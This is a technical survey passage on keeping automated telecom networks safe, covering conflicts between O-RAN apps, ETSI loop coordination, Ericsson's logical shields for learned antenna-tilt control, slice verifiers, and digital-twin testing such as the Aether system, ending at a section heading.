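Software can find a direct conflict by comparing commands. "Cell A, transmit power, 20 watts" and "cell A, transmit power, 40 watts" set the same parameter, so a detector can stop the second command before it takes effect. But "cell A, antenna tilt, 6 degrees" and "cell A, offset, 2 decibels" share only the cell, and the detector can't tell from the commands alone that both move the handover boundary. It needs a list of parameters that affect the same thing, which engineers can write, a standard can prescribe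 or software can learn from performance data. No such list exists for implicit conflicts. The detector that Adamczyk and Kliks propose waits until performance drops and users have had worse service, then searches for recent commands that correlate with the drop.

Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit therefore depends partly on what the operator knows. Wadud and colleagues consider the O-RAN Alliance's definitions unclear and give their own example of an implicit conflict. A load-balancing app moves phones from a crowded cell into its neighbors, while an energy-saving app lowers the neighbors' transmit power. The phones then get a weak signal, and more handovers fail. If an engineer put transmit power and offset on the same list, the detector that Adamczyk and Kliks describe could catch this conflict in advance.

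O-RAN SC is the community that develops the open-source software for the near-real-time controller. Its *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023) describes a conflict manager that records each setting an xApp requests and clears the record after a set time. Before sending a command, an xApp can check with the manager whether it would clash with a recorded one. If the manager reports a clash, the xApp is supposed to discard the command. The check is optional, however, and the manager doesn't block commands from xApps that skip it. This version handles only direct conflicts, the easier case, and leaves indirect conflicts for a later version.

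Adamczyk and Kliks would instead route every command through the detector, which could pass, alter or block it. This would add delay, which matters when some loops have only 10 milliseconds to act.

### Profiling apps in a sandbox

An operator would rather learn about a conflict before deployment. PACIFISTA, which Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts conflicts from the way each app behaves by itself. A later paper by much the same group, Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, describes the procedure:

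1. Profile: each app runs alone in a test network under a range of conditions. PACIFISTA records the app's settings and the network's performance at regular intervals.
2. Compare: for each variable, it compares the distribution of values under one app with the distribution under another.
3. Score: it gives each pair of apps a severity index between 0 and 1.
4. Select: from the apps that the operator wants, it returns a set that can run together with an acceptable level of conflict.

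The comparison uses cumulative curves, which plot how much of the time a variable was at or below each value. In an invented example, two apps divide up resource blocks, the units of a base station's radio channel. An energy-saving app gives a group of phones 10 blocks half the time and 20 the other half. A throughput app gives the same group 30 blocks half the time and 40 the other half. The energy-saving app is at or below 25 blocks all of the time and the throughput app none of the time, so the gap between the curves at that value is 1, the largest possible.

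This largest gap, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is useful for detecting a conflict but is a poor measure of its severity, because it is 1 whenever the two ranges don't overlap, however far apart they are. PACIFISTA therefore measures severity as the area between the curves divided by the range of values, which here is (0.5 × 10 + 1 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) / 30, or about 0.67.

Profiling reduces testing because 20 apps need only 20 profiles, whereas testing every pair would take 190 joint tests, and more if each pair ran at several speeds. But pairwise scores could miss problems that occur only when three apps run together.

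The 2024 experiments ran on Colosseum, a testbed at Northeastern University that connects real radio hardware to emulated surroundings. Phones lost 16% of their throughput even when two xApps had similar goals, and xApps with opposed goals degraded performance by up to 30%. Wadud and colleagues cite sandbox research in which throughput dropped 50% once the decisions of a throughput app and an energy-saving app began to oscillate.

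### From severity to predicted performance

In 2026, Brach del Prever and colleagues tried to predict how much a conflict would degrade service, which a severity score doesn't measure. Their experiment also ran on Colosseum, with one base station and three phones moving through an emulated center of Rome. An energy-saving xApp lowered the number of blocks for each phone's traffic in steps of three, and a throughput xApp raised it in the same steps.

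The two apps' profiles for the busiest phone differed greatly in one respect and only modestly in the others:

| Variable | Largest gap | Scaled area |
|---|---|---|
| Resource blocks | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Throughput | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Data waiting to be sent | 0.13 | 0.16 |

PACIFISTA's severity index for this pair, the average area for the two performance variables, was only 0.20. Brach del Prever and colleagues attribute the low value to the radio and traffic conditions, under which the conflict over blocks had little effect on service. The three phones together requested only 3.5 Mb/s. The same two apps might well score much higher in a crowded cell, where blocks are scarce, so an operator who profiled them under light traffic could approve a harmful pair.

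The prediction relies on the fact that in a direct conflict the latest command stands. An app that sends commands more often has its way for more of the time. If app i sends a command every τ_i seconds, its weight is

w_i = (1/τ_i) / Σ_j (1/τ_j),

and the predicted curve is the weighted average of the apps' separate curves. When the energy-saving app acts every 2 seconds and the throughput app every 10, the weights are 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17.

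Brach del Prever and colleagues then ran both apps together at three combinations of speeds. The predicted and measured throughput curves never differed by more than 0.17. The prediction for resource blocks was worse, with a gap of 0.45 when the energy-saving app acted more often. In that combination, the network seldom reached the low allocations in the energy-saving app's profile, because that app guarantees enough blocks to meet requests and changes the allocation only in small steps.

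The method assumes that an app behaves the same way alongside other apps as it does alone, and Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that it may become less accurate when apps react strongly to each other. It would work for the earlier handover conflict, where each function keeps returning the threshold to its own preferred value. It would fail if load balancing made a bigger change each time another function undid its last one, because load balancing would never do that when running alone in a sandbox.

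### What a profile can't rule out

A profile only samples an app's behavior, so a clean record is limited evidence of safety, as Rogers's five successful phases were. If a harmful conflict has a 3% chance of occurring in each trial, 100 independent trials will show none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Trials in one emulated city with three phones also fall far short of independently sampling the conditions a live network will encounter. A software update can make a profile obsolete, and an app that keeps learning after deployment may drift from its profile without any update.

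Statesman avoids this problem because it checks the state that a change would produce, regardless of what led the application to propose it. A radio controller could do something similar for simple limits. For example, it could refuse every command that sets a cell's power below 10 watts, whether or not the app that sent it had been profiled. That would guarantee the power setting, but not that a phone behind a hill has a signal. PACIFISTA addresses the performance that users get, but offers only an estimate.

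### Settling conflicts in a running network

Since profiling will miss some conflicts, researchers have also proposed ways to resolve them during operation. The simplest is a priority rule, which gives precedence to the more important app. In Adamczyk and Kliks's simulation, a conflict framework with such a rule significantly improved network performance but slightly reduced reliability. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on real equipment in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*. According to *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026), which lists earlier tests, the over-the-air trial in this line of work covered only direct conflicts, using three commercial phones and two xApps that both changed how resource blocks were divided.

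A priority rule gives the losing app nothing. Game-theoretic methods look for a compromise, for instance the setting with the highest product of the apps' satisfaction scores. Suppose that a coverage app and an energy-saving app rate three power levels between 0 and 1:

| Power | Coverage app | Energy-saving app | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
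| Low | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The controller chooses medium power, which neither app scored highest. This works only if the scores are accurate and comparable, and vendors have an incentive to overstate their apps' needs. Brach del Prever and colleagues note that an early method of this kind, from 2023, was tested only in a theoretical scenario.

*COMIX* (Giannopoulos, Spantideas and colleagues, 2025) adds a trial on a digital twin. When an app that maximizes data rates and an app that maximizes energy efficiency request different transmit power levels, the controller tests their actions on the twin before changing the live network, so its choice depends on how accurately the twin models that network.

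Wadud and colleagues trained neural networks to sort conflicts into the three types, using artificial conflicts among 5 to 50 xApps. They also simulated a network based on the layout of real cell sites in Dublin, where an energy-saving app conflicted with one that prevents failed handovers. Their method classified conflicts 3.2 times faster than fixed rules, with nearly perfect accuracy. However, the artificial conflicts come from a generator that already contains the relations between settings and performance, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that the neural networks would find a relation nobody has thought of. The process also starts only after a performance target has been missed, so faster classification shortens the harm but doesn't prevent it.

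*Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2025) addresses the missing relations by using a neural network to reconstruct the graph of which apps affect which settings. It criticizes existing methods for assuming that all conflicts are known beforehand. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes related work that also predicts which xApp is the root cause, or estimates how much a setting changes performance. Engineers can use inferred links to help decide what to test, but the absence of a link doesn't prove that two apps are independent.

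Some conflicts may not be worth correcting. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) estimates the cost and benefit of each intervention. In 30 simulated runs with four xApps, its method corrected 19.8% of the conflicts, deferred 66.8% and tolerated 13.4%. Its net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of a system that always intervened. The result depends on the costs assigned to interventions and to poor service, and an operator with emergency callers in a cell might set them very differently. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (November 2026) simulates a coverage app and an energy-saving app that both set transmit power. Its method also tries to keep signal strength within a required limit when deciding how to handle conflicts.

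| Method | When it acts | Kind of test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFISTA | Before deployment | Emulated radio conditions | Losses of 16% to 30% from conflicting apps |
| Priority rules | When an app sends a command | Simulation, then over the air with three phones | Better performance, slightly lower reliability in simulation |
| *COMIX* | Before a disputed command goes live | Simulation | Energy savings |
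| Learned classification | After a missed performance target | Artificial data and simulation | 3.2 times faster than rules |
| Cost-aware triage | After detection | 30 simulated runs | 3.9 times the net benefit of always intervening |

These results measure different things, so they can't show which method is best. Better tests are hard to arrange because, as Wadud and colleagues explain, most xApps are not open source, running several together doesn't necessarily produce every type of conflict, and safety rules limit experiments on live networks.

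### Loops in separate domains

The methods so far deal with apps on one controller. An operator also runs closed loops in other parts of its network, such as the fiber links behind the base stations, and a decision in one part can spoil the result in another. ETSI's group on zero-touch management (ZSM) covers this in ZSM 009-1, a specification from June 2021. The specification calls each separately managed part a domain and allows an end-to-end loop to supervise the loops inside the domains.

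Control loops at different levels coordinate by delegation and escalation. The higher loop gives a lower one a goal and limits within which it may act alone. The lower loop acknowledges the goal and may negotiate. If it can't reach the goal with the means under its control, it escalates, and can report what it has already tried.

Suppose the end-to-end loop divides the hospital video link's 50 ms limit into 20 ms for the radio domain and 30 ms for the fiber domain. The radio loop can't get below 24 ms, even after giving the video priority, so it escalates the problem to the end-to-end loop. The end-to-end loop finds that the fiber domain needs only 22 ms and changes the limits to 25 ms each. If the fiber domain had no time to spare, the end-to-end loop would have to pass the problem on, for example to an engineer.

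Loops at the same level have no higher-level loop to divide the limits among them. They can exchange goals and information and adjust their own policies, or request help from each other.

ZSM 009-1 also defines pause points, which resemble the stop points in self-configuring base stations. An authorized person or program can make a loop halt at a chosen stage, inspect and edit its planned actions, and then resume or stop it. A pause can have a time limit, after which the loop stops or continues automatically, depending on how it was set up. If it continues, missing the notification has the same effect as approving the action. ETSI expects supervision to decrease as trust grows, as 3GPP does with its open-loop mode.

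A coordination service can compare control loops' plans before the loops act. It checks which resources each plan targets and when, reports conflicts, and may recommend the best combination of plans. Like OpenKedge, it could miss a conflict between two plans that target different equipment but together overload one link, such as when one plan puts base stations to sleep and the other reroutes fiber traffic.

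ZSM 009-1 requires every loop to have a priority but doesn't define how to use it to resolve a conflict. It requires a log of the loops' actions but only recommends support for avoiding conflicts. The coordination function should determine whether an action did harm and how to undo it, but ETSI left most of the necessary capabilities for later. In 2022 ETSI added a part on practical uses, and in 2023 one on advanced topics such as learning. In slides for a July 2025 workshop with the ZSM group, 3GPP listed conflict management and loop coordination among the features of Release 19.

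### Two vendors' energy apps in a British trial

A trial whose partners included the British operator BT came close to the situation these methods are meant for. *ARIANE II Project Closure Report* (Searle, 2025) describes the £2.5 million government-supported project, which ran from April to December 2025. HCLTech and NetReply each supplied an energy-saving rApp, and both ran on a non-real-time controller from a third company, Capgemini. The rApps could switch off cells or reduce the number of antennas in use. The partners tested them on a small indoor network with three cells and on a simulated network with six sites and hundreds of users.

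| rApp | Energy saved, simulated | Energy saved, indoor network |
|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | 6.17% | 2.6% |
| NetReply | 5.85% | 2.02% |

The indoor savings were lower partly because the project lacked full control of the radio units, and NetReply's rApp could switch off only one of the three cells. HCLTech's indoor figure covers the unit that processes the signals. The company also reports that total power fell by 6.92%, from 510 to 488 watts, but that drop is only 4.3%. Both companies report that service quality did not suffer.

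The trial showed that rApps from two vendors can work on a third vendor's controller. Getting them to do so is an obstacle for operators who want to mix suppliers. But Searle reports the savings for each rApp separately and gives no result for both controlling the same cells at once. Two energy-saving apps could clash even though they share a goal, as Microsoft's applications could over switches A and B. If two cells cover the same street, each app could switch off a different one and rely on the other to stay on.

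A conflict detector in Capgemini's controller might not have prevented this in the simulated network, because the project collected data through the controller but sent configuration changes directly to the simulator. A joint trial would need to send both rApps' commands through one checker and include a rule that at least one of the two cells stays on.

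## Learned antenna control behind a logical safety check

A rule that one of two cells must stay on is easy to check, because a command to switch off a cell specifies which cell. Changes to antenna tilt are harder to check, because a command to tilt an antenna down by one degree doesn't show how many phones will lose their signal. The check therefore needs a model of what tilting does. Researchers at Ericsson built such a check in 2021 for a controller that learns to set the tilt by trial and error.

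### What the controller learns

Tilting an antenna further down concentrates its signal on a smaller area. The cell can then carry more traffic and interferes less with neighboring cells, but if the antenna tilts too far, phones at the edge of the cell lose coverage. Operators usually adjust the angle remotely, following rules written by experts.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores each result. Over many trials, it learns which action in each situation brings the most reward in the long run.

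Ericsson's agent can tilt an antenna up or down by a fixed step or leave it alone, and its reward combines coverage, capacity and interference into one number. The agent has to try bad settings to learn that they are bad. Even after training, it may give up coverage for a larger gain in capacity, just as optimizing the weighted score in the hospital example could break the delay limit. A shield between the agent and the network is meant to prevent both risks by blocking any action that a formal model shows could break a safety rule.

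### From measurements to a blocked action

Nikou and Orlić (2021), in *Symbolic Reinforcement Learning for Safe RAN Control*, presented the design as a demonstration, and Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Safe RAN control*, described it in full. It works as follows:

1. Record: the agent trains in a simulator, which logs each situation, the action taken and the situation that followed.
2. Simplify: software divides each measurement into a few ranges, such as low, medium and high coverage. Each combination of ranges is a state.
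3. Learn a model: from the log, it estimates how often each action leads from one state to another.
4. Translate the rule: an engineer's rule becomes an automaton, a small diagram that tracks whether the rule still holds.
5. Combine: software joins the model to the automaton and searches for paths that break the rule.
6. Block: the shield refuses actions that are too likely to start such a path.

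The second step could produce far too many states. The agent observes at least 15 measurements per cell, and dividing each into ten ranges gives at least 10¹⁵ combinations. Nikou and colleagues therefore build "companion" models that contain only the measurements a rule mentions. For a rule that mentions three measurements, the model has 1,000 states.

Engineers write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The rule that coverage must never fall below 95% of users is

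□(coverage ≥ 95%).

Suppose the model has four states: Ample (at least 98% of users covered), Adequate (96–98%), Marginal (95–96%) and Failed (below 95%). The log gives these invented probabilities for the next state:

| State | Tilt down | Hold | Tilt up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | Ample 60%, Adequate 40% | Ample | Ample |
| Adequate | Adequate 50%, Marginal 50% | Adequate | Ample |
| Marginal | Marginal 40%, Failed 60% | Marginal 70%, Failed 30% | Adequate 70%, Failed 30% |

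The calculation runs backwards from Failed and assumes that the agent will take the safest actions afterwards. In Marginal, the safest action is to tilt up, which still fails 30% of the time because some users move out of range first. Tilting down in Adequate leads to Marginal half the time, so its risk is 0.5 × 30% = 15%. Nikou and colleagues block an action when its risk of leading to a violation reaches 10%, so the shield blocks tilting down in Adequate. A check of only the next step would have allowed it, since no action leads directly from Adequate to Failed. In Ample, tilting down is allowed because the agent can hold once it reaches Adequate.

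Marginal has no action below the limit, so the shield needs a fallback. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a fixed emergency action or the safest available action, which here is to tilt up.

### Rules that don't match their descriptions

Engineers choose a rule from a list but don't approve individual tilts. The interface shows the agent's chosen actions in blue and the blocked ones in red, and engineers can switch the shield off. If the model contains no safe path, someone has to relax the rule, which Nikou and colleagues did by trial and error. An operator would want to control that step carefully, because a rule loosened until the agent can act may no longer protect what the engineer cared about.

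Writing the rule correctly is difficult even for specialists. Nikou and colleagues describe their first rule as saying that signal-to-noise ratio, coverage and quality never degrade together. The formula they print is

□(¬sinrLow ∧ quaHigh ∧ covHigh),

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". This requires all three to be good all the time, which is much stricter. If coverage alone drops, the formula is violated but the English sentence is not. Their second rule has the opposite problem. The description says that the antenna "never overshoots", meaning that its signal never reaches too far into other cells, but the formula contains ◇¬osHigh, which requires only that overshooting be absent at some point. A verifier would enforce the formulas, whatever the engineer had read in the list.

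Shields are also poorly suited to enforcing rules that something must eventually happen. A year of bad coverage doesn't violate a rule that coverage will eventually be high, because coverage could still improve. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield can keep the agent out of states from which the goal is unreachable, but making the agent reach the goal requires further assumptions or more forceful intervention.

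### Results in simulation

Nikou and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated city network with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. Under the first rule, the share of safe states rose from 76% without the shield to 81.6% with it. They also report that the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. The total reward rose by 68.5%. They think this may be because the shield kept coverage and quality, which are both part of the reward, in good ranges.

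Almost a fifth of the states were still unsafe with the shield on. Nikou and colleagues say that a stricter limit than 10% would lower this number, but too strict a shield can hurt performance. In a simulated drone delivery in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield that tolerated no risk forced a long detour and reduced the final reward, while shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let the agent learn faster and get more reward than it did without a shield.

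The gain in reward is hard to interpret. The reward formula Nikou and colleagues print can never give a positive number, yet they report totals of 24,704 and 41,622.5, which must be on some other scale. They also compare the shielded agent only with the same agent unshielded, not with the expert rules operators already use.

Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020), another Ericsson group, had made that comparison a few months earlier in a simulator of the same size. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, they also call their safeguard a shield, but it contains no logical rule. They count an action as safe if it does at least as well as a trusted controller would. One version uses a neural network to predict the result of each proposed tilt and picks the tilt with the best predicted result. The other gives control to the trusted controller with probability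 k, which starts near 1 and drops by 0.1 whenever the average reward holds steady or improves.

Without a safeguard, the agent initially performed well below the expert rules. With either version of the safeguard, it started at about their level and eventually did better in most cases. But k never rises again, so after about ten such steps nothing restrains the agent, even if the network later changes. Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also define safety relative to an existing controller, and train an improved one on that controller's logged decisions. This approach needs no formula or model of states, but it can't express a limit that the existing controller sometimes breaks.

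### Live trials without the logical shield

Ericsson presents the logical shield as a research demonstration, and no live trial seems to have followed. Ericsson has tried learned tilt control on real networks, but its undated article on two such trials, *AI*, does not mention a logical check.

In one trial, in Malaga with the Spanish operator MásMóvil, the agent first trained in a simulator. It then adjusted 127 of the area's 267 cells in eight rounds over five weeks, while continuing to learn. Nobody filtered the changes by hand before they took effect. Download speeds in busy hours rose by 12%. Ericsson monitored the other cells for comparison but does not give their results, so some of the gain could have had other causes.

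Ericsson also offers learned tilt control as an rApp. Its product page advertises automation of the whole process, including applying the tilt, but lists the product as not closed-loop.

### When the learned model is wrong

The shield's calculation, like a network verifier's proof, is only as reliable as the model it uses. Nikou and colleagues left to future work the task of developing guarantees that account for confidence in the model.

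A model can be wrong because it is based on too little data. Suppose the log contains only 20 cases of tilting down in Adequate, 5 of which led to Marginal. The estimated risk is 0.25 × 30% = 7.5%, and the shield allows the action. But with so few cases, the true frequency could plausibly be as high as 49%, which would make the risk almost 15%.

A conservative shield uses the high end of that range. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a range for each probability and assume the worst value within it. In the example, their approach would block the action after 20 cases but allow it after 500 cases with the same average, because the upper end would then be about 29% and the risk 8.7%. They prove that such a shield keeps the risk under the limit with high confidence, and their experiments show that shields built on single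 estimates can let the risk exceed it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to logged data, which would suit an operator that doesn't want an agent experimenting on customers.

More data doesn't help if the states are too coarse. The Adequate state covers the range from 96% to 98%. Suppose that tilting down leads to Marginal 10% of the time from the top of that range and 90% of the time from the bottom, and that 80% of the logged cases come from the top. The average is then 26%, which gives a risk of 7.8%, so the shield allows the action everywhere in the range. But the real risk for a cell at the bottom is 27%. Companion models worsen this problem by leaving out measurements, and Nikou and colleagues had not yet assessed how much that reduces accuracy.

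The agent also controls each cell independently, so two neighboring cells could each make a tilt change that is safe on its own but together leave a gap in coverage. Unlike Statesman's checker, a model of one cell doesn't include the changes planned for neighboring cells.

Worst-case ranges don't protect against a change in the network. If a new housing estate at the edge of the cell meant that holding in Adequate led to Marginal 40% of the time, the risk of holding would be at least 12%, but the shield would still treat it as zero until someone updated the model. The shield can also have the wrong state, for instance if few phones at the edge report their signal. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) handles misread states by allowing only actions that are safe for every state consistent with the observations, but it assumes that the effects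 of actions are known.

### Small risks add up

The 10% limit applies to one action at a time, so risk accumulates over several actions even if the model is perfect. An agent that takes ten actions, each with an independent 9% risk of a violation, has a 61% chance of at least one violation (1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61).

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield, even one that records the risks already taken, can both guarantee a limit on total risk and never interfere with a safe agent. Suppose an evening is equally likely to be busy or quiet, and the operator accepts a 50% chance of failure. On busy evenings, one agent uses a tilt that is certain to fail, and on quiet evenings it uses a safe one. Another agent does the reverse. Both stay within the limit. But a shield that never interferes with either would also let through a third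 agent that uses the failing tilt every evening, because the shield can check only what an agent does on the kind of evening that occurs. To enforce the limit, it has to interfere with at least one of the two acceptable agents.

Heck and colleagues therefore use logs of past behavior to build shields that guarantee the limit first and gradually permit more actions, but a permissive shield can require very large logs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent a risk budget, which the shield updates after each step. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. When no action is safe enough, it allows only actions nearly as safe as the safest one.

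### Fallbacks and monitoring

Some designs also monitor whether conditions still resemble earlier ones, since a model can go out of date. *VeriRAN* (Basaran and Dressler, 2026) does this for slices, which are shares of a network's capacity reserved for different kinds of traffic. Each second, two agents propose how to divide the capacity, and a program with fixed rules approves, trims or replaces the proposal. The program reserves at least 25% for urgent traffic, or 40% under stress, and limits how far the shares can move in one step. If the measurements are stale or very unlike earlier ones, it ignores the agents and moves toward a preset division that favors urgent traffic. For example, one step would raise urgent traffic's share from 25% to 41.5%.

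On a testbed, urgent traffic missed its service targets 1.66% of the time without these rules and 0.40% with them. The rules also reduced total throughput by about 2%. They guarantee the share but not the resulting delay, so urgent traffic still missed some targets.

*SafeSlice* (2025) instead uses a learned model to estimate whether a division of capacity is safe, and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe alternative. This is more flexible than fixed minimums, but the check may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the agent. In their survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) call for monitoring and a way to roll back changes during live operation. Nikou and colleagues' design has no rollback, so a tilt that the shield wrongly allowed would stay until the agent or an engineer corrected it.

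### The slice-verifier

Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) use "verification" in a weaker sense in *On AI Verification in Open RAN*. They consider formal methods too slow for controllers that act several times a second, partly because each decision affects the next and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Their slice-verifier is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. It predicts which of three slices a user belongs to from the user's data rate, packets sent and data waiting to be sent.

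The prediction is useful because the operator already knows which slice each user belongs to and can compare the two. An agent that treats each slice differently leaves a recognizable pattern in the measurements. If the measurements for a user in the urgent slice start to resemble those of an ordinary user, the agent may be misallocating capacity, or conditions may have drifted from those in its training.

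The tree was right 82% of the time for an agent that maximizes data rates and 91% for one that keeps delays low. The 82% figure comes partly from artificial data, because there were too few real samples. At that accuracy, the tree puts 18 of every 100 users in the wrong slice even when the agent is behaving as usual, so a gate that blocked the agent after each mismatch would stop many good decisions. A rising number of mismatches is a better signal than a single mismatch.

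Soundrarajan and colleagues say that the tree checks for consistency and offers no formal guarantee. An agent that has always starved one slice would pass, because its behavior would be consistent. An antenna shield would check each action against a coverage rule and could block it before it took effect. When the slice-verifier detects a problem, the operator is supposed to update, withdraw or replace the agent, or call in an engineer, but until that happens the agent keeps issuing new settings every 250 milliseconds.

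## Testing changes on a digital twin before deployment

A digital twin lets an operator look for a learned controller's mistakes away from the live network, where a weak safeguard could let them through. ITU-T (2022), the telecom standards arm of a United Nations agency, describes a digital twin network in Recommendation Y.3090 as "a virtual representation of a physical network", with a "real-time interactive mapping" between the two. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Network Digital Twin (NDT)*, the reference architecture of an IRTF research group, name five elements: data, models, interfaces, a mapping between the twin and the network, and the logic that uses the results. In their example, an inner loop tests solutions on the twin until it finds a satisfactory one, and an outer loop applies that solution to the network.

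Zhou and colleagues also allow a twin to run as an isolated simulation, without live data, when an operator uses it to assess a configuration change. Their description is broad enough to cover four quite different kinds of software.

### Four kinds of twin

Emulation runs the manufacturers' own router software on ordinary servers, with virtual links in place of cables. It predicts the forwarding tables the real routers would compute. In *CrystalNet*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2017) developed it for Microsoft's large production networks. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) emulated 30 routers from Google's network and fed them millions of recorded routes. The copy took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about 3 minutes for its routes to stabilize. Hardware requirements are falling, and in *REAL*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) fit 4,500 routers onto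 four ordinary servers, partly by emulating the network in pieces.

Emulation reproduces bugs in the routers' software but not faults in their hardware. The result can also depend on the order in which routers' messages arrive, and a single run shows only one possible result. Copying too little of the network also causes errors. ByteDance studied its past incidents and found it hard to draw a safe boundary around the part to emulate, according to Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues. Gao (2024) adds that emulating only the devices under test is not enough to catch the impact of a change.

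A packet simulator predicts delays and losses for a given set of routes and traffic by following each packet through models of queues and links. In *RouteNet-Gauss*, Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues (2025) found that the widely used simulator OMNeT++ took about 80 minutes to simulate 5 million packets. If each packet is 500 bytes, a link carrying 8 Gb/s transmits that many in two and a half seconds. They also sent the same traffic through real equipment, and the simulated delays differed from the measured ones by about half on average. Manufacturers don't always publish details such as queue sizes, which may explain part of the gap. The error was less than a tenth of a millisecond, so it could matter inside a data center but would hardly matter for the hospital's 50 ms limit.

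A learned performance model predicts similar quantities from past measurements, without following individual packets. Güemes-Palau and colleagues trained one on their real equipment, and it produced predictions in 2.4 seconds regardless of the number of packets. Its average error in delay was 2–3% on artificial traffic. On recorded internet traffic, the error rose to 13% for the average delay and 30% for the 99th percentile, the delay that only one packet in 100 exceeds. At that percentile, the simulator's average error was 91 microseconds, compared with 270 for the learned model. The learned model was therefore least accurate for the slowest packets, which are the most likely to exceed a delay limit. On another dataset, also from a real network, *M3Net* (2025) reports a delay error of 17.8% for its own model and 43.4% for an earlier one.

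The fourth kind is a network verifier's formal model of forwarding, which uses hand-written rules for how routers turn their configurations into forwarding tables. It takes little computing power but doesn't cover delay. Its errors typically come from settings that the rules omit or handle incorrectly. Krentsel and colleagues gave 1,500 of Google's production configurations to Batfish, a popular open-source verifier, and it could not process any of them. In a three-router test, Batfish reported that the second router could not reach the first, although the two connected when running the manufacturer's own software. Batfish had ignored an address because the line that set it came before a line that Batfish's rules required first.

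### How Aether plans and runs its tests

*Aether*, a system that Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom presented in April 2026, combines a formal model, a packet simulator and a learned model in one twin. Its developers plan to add emulation. Five AI agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, operate the twin. One of them talks to the engineer and assigns work, and another looks up facts about the network for the rest. A change goes through these steps:

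1. Copy: at intervals, software imports the network's configuration and state into a searchable map.
2. Read the purpose: an engineer describes the change in a ticket. An agent works out which devices it affects and what could go wrong.
3. Plan: a second agent writes a list of tests for this particular change.
4. Write the change: an engineer, or automation outside Aether, produces the new configuration.
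5. Test: a third agent applies the configuration to a copy of the twin, chooses a tool for each test and runs it. Batfish handles routes and filters, for example, while the simulator or the learned model estimates delay and loss.
6. Reach a verdict: a single failed test is enough to reject the change. The engineer reads the report and can correct the change and try again. A person makes the final decision to deploy.

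One of Aether's test cases comes from a real incident at a large internet provider. The provider moved the announcement of a block of addresses from one router to another. The new router announced the whole block but lacked routes to some of its addresses. Routers in the core split their traffic evenly, so half of the connections to those addresses reached the new router and were dropped.

A test that opened one connection would have missed this fault half the time. Aether's planner used the purpose of the change to write more exact tests, such as checks that the right address block was announced and that certain narrower routes were absent. But opening ten independent connections would also have exposed the fault 99.9% of the time, so this case is weak evidence that tests need to be based on the purpose of a change. The purpose matters more when a change is meant to block traffic, because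 a lost connection may then mean the change worked.

### What Aether caught and what it wrongly rejected

The main evaluation covered eight kinds of change, including router maintenance, a firewall update and a link migration, each with one correct and one faulty version. A network expert prepared the requests and the right answers with help from generative AI, and a language model reworded each request in three ways. The developers ran the combinations ten times. Separately, they replayed two past incidents on a laboratory replica of the provider's network, with 25 routers and more than 30,000 lines of configuration.

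| Result | Eight designed changes | Incident: routing loop | Incident: lost connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes rejected | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 64% | 57% | 90% |
| Average time | 223 seconds | 414 seconds | 395 seconds |

The paper's abstract advertises 100% error detection, which applies only to the two incidents.

Aether rejected roughly half of the correct changes in its evaluation. It rejects 94 of every 100 faulty changes, and if those make up 64% of all rejections, it also rejects about 53 correct changes. The evaluation had as many correct versions as faulty ones, so that is about 53 of every 100 correct changes. In a live network, where most changes are correct, the share of rejections that are justified would be well below 64%. If 50 of every 1,000 changes were faulty and these rates held, Aether would reject 47 faulty changes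 and about 500 correct ones, so fewer than one rejection in ten would be justified. Engineers who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

Aether's developers point out that the share of justified rejections rises to 89% if they count only the test aimed at the main fault, but an engineer with a new change doesn't know which test that is. Many of the false alarms could still be avoidable, because they came from tests that needed data missing from the map or from faulty database queries written by the lookup agent, rather than from the twin's predictions.

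The missed faults were concentrated in one scenario, router maintenance with a broken backup path, where Aether caught only 60%. Such a fault does no harm until the main path fails. The test plans also varied from run to run. In the routing-loop incident, a quarter of the runs left out the end-to-end connectivity test, although other tests caught the fault. Microsoft's Statesman tested the same invariants on every change. An operator could combine the two approaches by keeping a fixed list of invariants and letting the agents add tests but not remove any.

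### Twins at China Telecom and China Mobile

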